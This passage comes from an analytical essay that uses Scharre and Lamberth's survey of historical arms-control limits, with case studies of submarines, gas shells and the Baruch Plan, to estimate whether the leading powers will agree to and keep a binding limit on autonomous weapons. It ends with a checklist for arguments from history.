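3. It restricted the weapons or operations of at least two leading military powers. Before 1945, these are Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia, Japan and the United States. After 1945, they are the United States, China, and the Soviet Union or Russia.

A limit counts as kept if Scharre and Lamberth judge that it worked, even with some exceptions, and it lasted 20 years. It counts as broken if they call it failed, short-lived or mixed.

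The survey gives outcomes in a separate column, so a user can cover that column while applying the three conditions. This only partly protects against choosing cases by their outcomes, because anyone who knows that armies used gas in 1915 can guess which conditions would remove that case. It therefore also helps to try other rules.

The first condition removes seven attempts, including Japan's restrictions on firearms. The second removes another seven, such as the unwritten American and Soviet restraint on neutron bombs. The third removes four: the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined; the nuclear-free zones; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Scharre and Lamberth rate all four as successes, though several European countries have since left the landmine treaty over Russian threats, as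 ThePrint reports.

### Twenty-six limits on major powers

The table sorts the remaining 26 limits. A dagger marks weapons that a leading power had already used or deployed when the limit was agreed.

| Type of limit | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on a weapon | Exploding bullets (1868), expanding bullets† (1899), poison (1899), weapons that cause needless injury (1899), gas and germ weapons† (1925), biological weapons† (1972), environmental warfare (1976), fragments that X-rays can't detect (1980), intermediate-range missiles† (1987), chemical weapons† (1993), blinding lasers (1995) | Gas shells (1899), bombs dropped from balloons (1899) |
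| Ban on tests, or on weapons in a certain place | Antarctica (1959), nuclear tests† (1963), weapons of mass destruction in space (1967), weapons on the moon (1967), nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971) | None |
| Limit on numbers | Missile defences† (1972), long-range nuclear weapons† (from 1972) | Warships† (1922), tanks and aircraft in Europe† (1991) |
| Rules on how to use a weapon | None | Bombing of undefended towns (1907), submarine attacks on merchant ships† (1930), landmines† (1980), incendiary weapons† (1980) |

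The powers kept 18 of the 26 limits, or 69%. Adding back the four that failed the third condition would raise that to 22 of 30, or 73%.

If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 84%. But six of the limits come from the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, and four from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which countries are now discussing autonomous weapons. Grouping limits that came from related negotiations gives about ten families. The average rate across the families is 70%, almost the same as without grouping, but the interval widens to 39% to 89%.

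The type of limit seems to matter a lot. The powers kept 16 of 18 complete bans on a weapon, a test or a place, and none of the four rules that allowed a weapon but restricted its use. Scharre and Lamberth explain this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a line, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. But they illustrate the idea with these same cases, so the cases can't test it independently. The rules on use also covered bombers and submarines, which were among the most valuable weapons of their time, and the powers might have broken any limit on those.

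### Two disputed codings

Scharre and Lamberth call the 1972 ban on biological weapons generally successful. But the Soviet Union was building its secret programme when it joined, so for a claim about major powers, the treaty looks more like a failure. Recoding it as a failure lowers the rate from 69% to 65%.

The other dispute is about the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. Scharre and Lamberth say that both succeeded during the Cold War and collapsed afterwards. Each lasted about 30 years, so both pass the 20-year test, but a critic could count them as failures because the powers later abandoned them. Doing so lowers the rate to 62%, and making both disputed changes lowers it to 58%. Requiring only ten years would raise the rate to 77%, because the limits on warships and on forces in Europe lasted about 15 years each.

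A bigger difference appears when we separate the limits that went through a world war. The powers kept five of the ten limits they agreed to before 1939 (50%), compared with 13 of the 16 they agreed to after 1945 (81%). The later limits may be better designed, but no war between leading powers has tested them. The 50% rate is therefore better evidence of whether a limit on AI would survive a war between the United States and China.

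### Three cases for close reading

#### A typical case: submarines

The rules for submarines fit the pattern because they restricted how navies could use a weapon, and they failed. The law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking and to make sure the crew was safe before sinking the ship. A submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to attack, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

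German submarines mostly obeyed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, Germany responded to a British blockade by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. The United States proposed that both sides go back to stopping and searching ships. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. After two years of alternating attacks and restraint, Germany gave up the rule altogether in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate. The powers wrote the rule into new treaties in 1930 and 1936, but abandoned it again in the Second World War.

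A submarine that obeyed the rule gave up stealth, its main advantage, and British precautions made obeying even more dangerous. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike could fail in the same way. It would slow the drone down and make it useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio link, so a losing side would be tempted to drop the rule.

#### A deviant case: gas shells

The 1899 ban on gas shells was complete, but it failed. Germany fired shells filled with irritants at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect. That April, it released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters near Ypres in Belgium, and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and by the end of the war they had used 66 million.

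The 1925 ban covered much the same weapon and largely held in the Second World War, although all the major powers had gas. The two bans make a rough matched pair. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was what the powers knew. In 1915 the powers hoped gas would end the stalemate. By 1939 they knew it wouldn't change the outcome of battles and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

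This explanation also fits the ban on bombs dropped from balloons, which states agreed to before they knew what air power could do. It fits the ban on blinding lasers less well, because that ban has lasted even though the lasers' value was also uncertain. However, no major war has tested it. If the explanation is right, limits on AI weapons are most fragile while generals still hope that the weapons will be decisive.

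#### A first case: the Baruch Plan

The survey has no entry for the Baruch Plan of 1946, the first formal proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, because it never led to a treaty. The plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American proposal for a United Nations agency that would own all uranium mining and refining, run its own reactors and inspect everyone else's. Zaidi and Dafoe, in excerpts reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, explain that people took such a radical idea seriously because a terrible war had just ended, many expected the next one to wipe out cities, and the atomic scientists campaigned for international control.

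Support soon weakened. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Because the plan was a first attempt, it is good evidence about how rivals react when the leader in a new technology offers to share control of it. The United States or China could be in that position with AI. But the plan is poor evidence that later attempts will fail. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that test-ban and non-proliferation regimes eventually followed. The test ban came 17 years after the plan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 24 years after. In Boudreaux's account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when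 both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Most of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list would make a similar plan harder for AI. AI is already important to the economy, and governments may have to act before an event as shocking as Hiroshima shows the danger. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas the military value of better AI has no obvious upper limit. But restricting one military use of AI would require much less of states than the Baruch Plan did.

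### Whether the powers will agree

The survey can't show how often negotiations succeed, because most of its entries are limits that states did agree on. But its text allows a rough check. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, and only six of those years, about a third, produced a binding limit that appears in the survey.

The current talks are about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on them by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries did not commit to binding rules. Around 100 of them wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks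 on new rules within two years* (2026).

The 100 supporters matter less for this claim than the countries that objected. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who says it would be hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join it. The convention also works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a text. It last added a binding protocol in 2003.

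The Geneva decision is still better for the claim than a breakdown would have been. The drafters can build on three years of work by an expert group, which adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript. States could also reach a narrower deal outside the convention. A reasonable range for the chance that all three powers accept some binding limit by 2036 is 10–35%. The top of the range is close to the success rate of the older meetings, and the bottom reflects American and Russian opposition.

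### Whether they would keep a limit on AI

The 69% applies to AI only if nothing important about keeping a limit has changed. At least three things could lower it.

*The type of limit.* ThePrint reports that the text under discussion in Geneva calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That is a rule on how to use a weapon, and the powers broke all four such rules in the table. Green and Armstrong would find the closest past case and predict the same outcome. The closest is probably the 1980 protocol on landmines, which belongs to the same convention and also set conditions on the use of a weapon that armies already had. It failed badly, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

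Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to verify a limit on military AI. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but the owner could change the software after they left. States could limit visible features such as size or range, as Cold War treaties did when they banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on rules for visible behaviour, such as how an unmanned ship acts near other ships, or restrict the supply of advanced chips. None of these methods would reliably show whether a person had approved a particular strike.

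This is a problem of overlap between the past cases and the target. Several limits in the table lasted without inspectors, but breaches were often easy to see. A gas attack, for example, has obvious victims, while a drone strike can look the same whether or not a person approved it. The nearest precedent is the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors and covered something easy to hide, and the Soviet Union broke it.

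Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, but their table has no column for it. A crude substitute is whether a leading power already had the weapon, which is marked here with a dagger. The powers kept eight of the 13 limits with daggers (62%) and ten of the 13 without (77%). The gap is too small to rely on, and would mostly disappear if two borderline cases, exploding bullets and environmental warfare, also had daggers. Autonomous weapons should probably have a dagger too. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says they are already in use and spreading fast. ABC News reports more limited use, with activists saying that such drones have appeared in a few conflicts but that nobody has deployed them widely.

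A limit on AI could also be a complete ban on something narrow, such as letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. States kept 11 of the 13 complete bans and none of the four rules on use. If we treat every success rate as equally likely before counting these cases, the estimated chance that a limit is kept is 80% for a complete ban and 17% for a rule on use. If the two types of limit are equally likely for AI, the average is about 48%. The difficulty of verification and the lack of any wartime test since 1945 are reasons to go lower, and 25–55% seems a fair range.

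### The estimate and the case against it

Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives the claim roughly a 2.5–19% chance of being true. Taking 20% for agreement and 40% for keeping the limit gives a single figure of 8%. These numbers are based partly on the historical counts, but the adjustments for AI are judgements.

Informal restraint is more likely than a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works, and none of the six informal limits since 1868 in their survey failed outright. But that record overstates how often informal limits succeed, because people rarely write down an unspoken agreement that never formed.

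An optimist could fairly argue that 8% is much too low because it gives too much weight to the Geneva talks. The powers need to accept only one limit, and they will naturally choose one that requires little sacrifice. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a statement and not a treaty, but it sets a clear limit, and neither side seems to want the freedom it would give up. The bans on weapons in Antarctica, in space and on the seabed began with similarly undemanding promises, and all of them lasted. On this view there might be a 60% chance of agreement and an 80% chance of compliance, or 48% overall.

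This argument justifies keeping the top of the range well above 8%. Its weakness is that the United States and Russia have had years to turn AI promises that demand little of them into binding ones, and have resisted. A limit that required no sacrifice would also do little to show that states can restrain a *useful* technology.

Some events would change the estimate a good deal:

| What happens | Agreement | Keeping the limit | Overall |
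|---|---|---|---|
| All three powers join a binding treaty | 100% | 25–55% | 25–55% |
| The 2028 deadline passes without a text | 5–15% | 25–55% | 1–8% |
| Engineers find a reliable way to check a weapon's software without exposing its secrets | 10–35% | 40–70% | 4–25% |

The last row probably understates the effect, since states that can check on each other may also be more willing to agree.

### A checklist for arguments from history

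1. Write the claim so that events could prove it wrong. Name the actors, the outcome, the deadline and how long the outcome must last.
2. Decide whether the claim is that something is possible, that it is frequent, that X causes it or that it works through a certain mechanism. This determines how many cases you need.
3. Write a rule for which cases count, using only facts that both sides can check. Leave out cases in which the outcome was impossible.
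4. Write the rule for scoring outcomes before you look them up.
5. Search for cases that dropped out of the record, such as failed negotiations, cancelled projects and secret programmes. If someone else made the list, find out how many cases they searched.
6. Score every case, and ask someone who disagrees with you to score them separately.
7. Report the count, the interval and the number of independent families.
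8. Change the most disputed scores and the start and end dates, and report how far the answer moves.
9. Study a typical case and a deviant one closely, and add a first case if the target has no precedent. Test any explanation you find on other cases.
10. Name the mechanism that should carry over to AI and the differences that would break it. Apply the same test to precedents you like and precedents you dislike.
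11. Estimate each step of the argument separately, then combine the estimates by a method you chose in advance. If you override the result, write down why.
12. Make the best case against your conclusion, and list the events that would change your mind.
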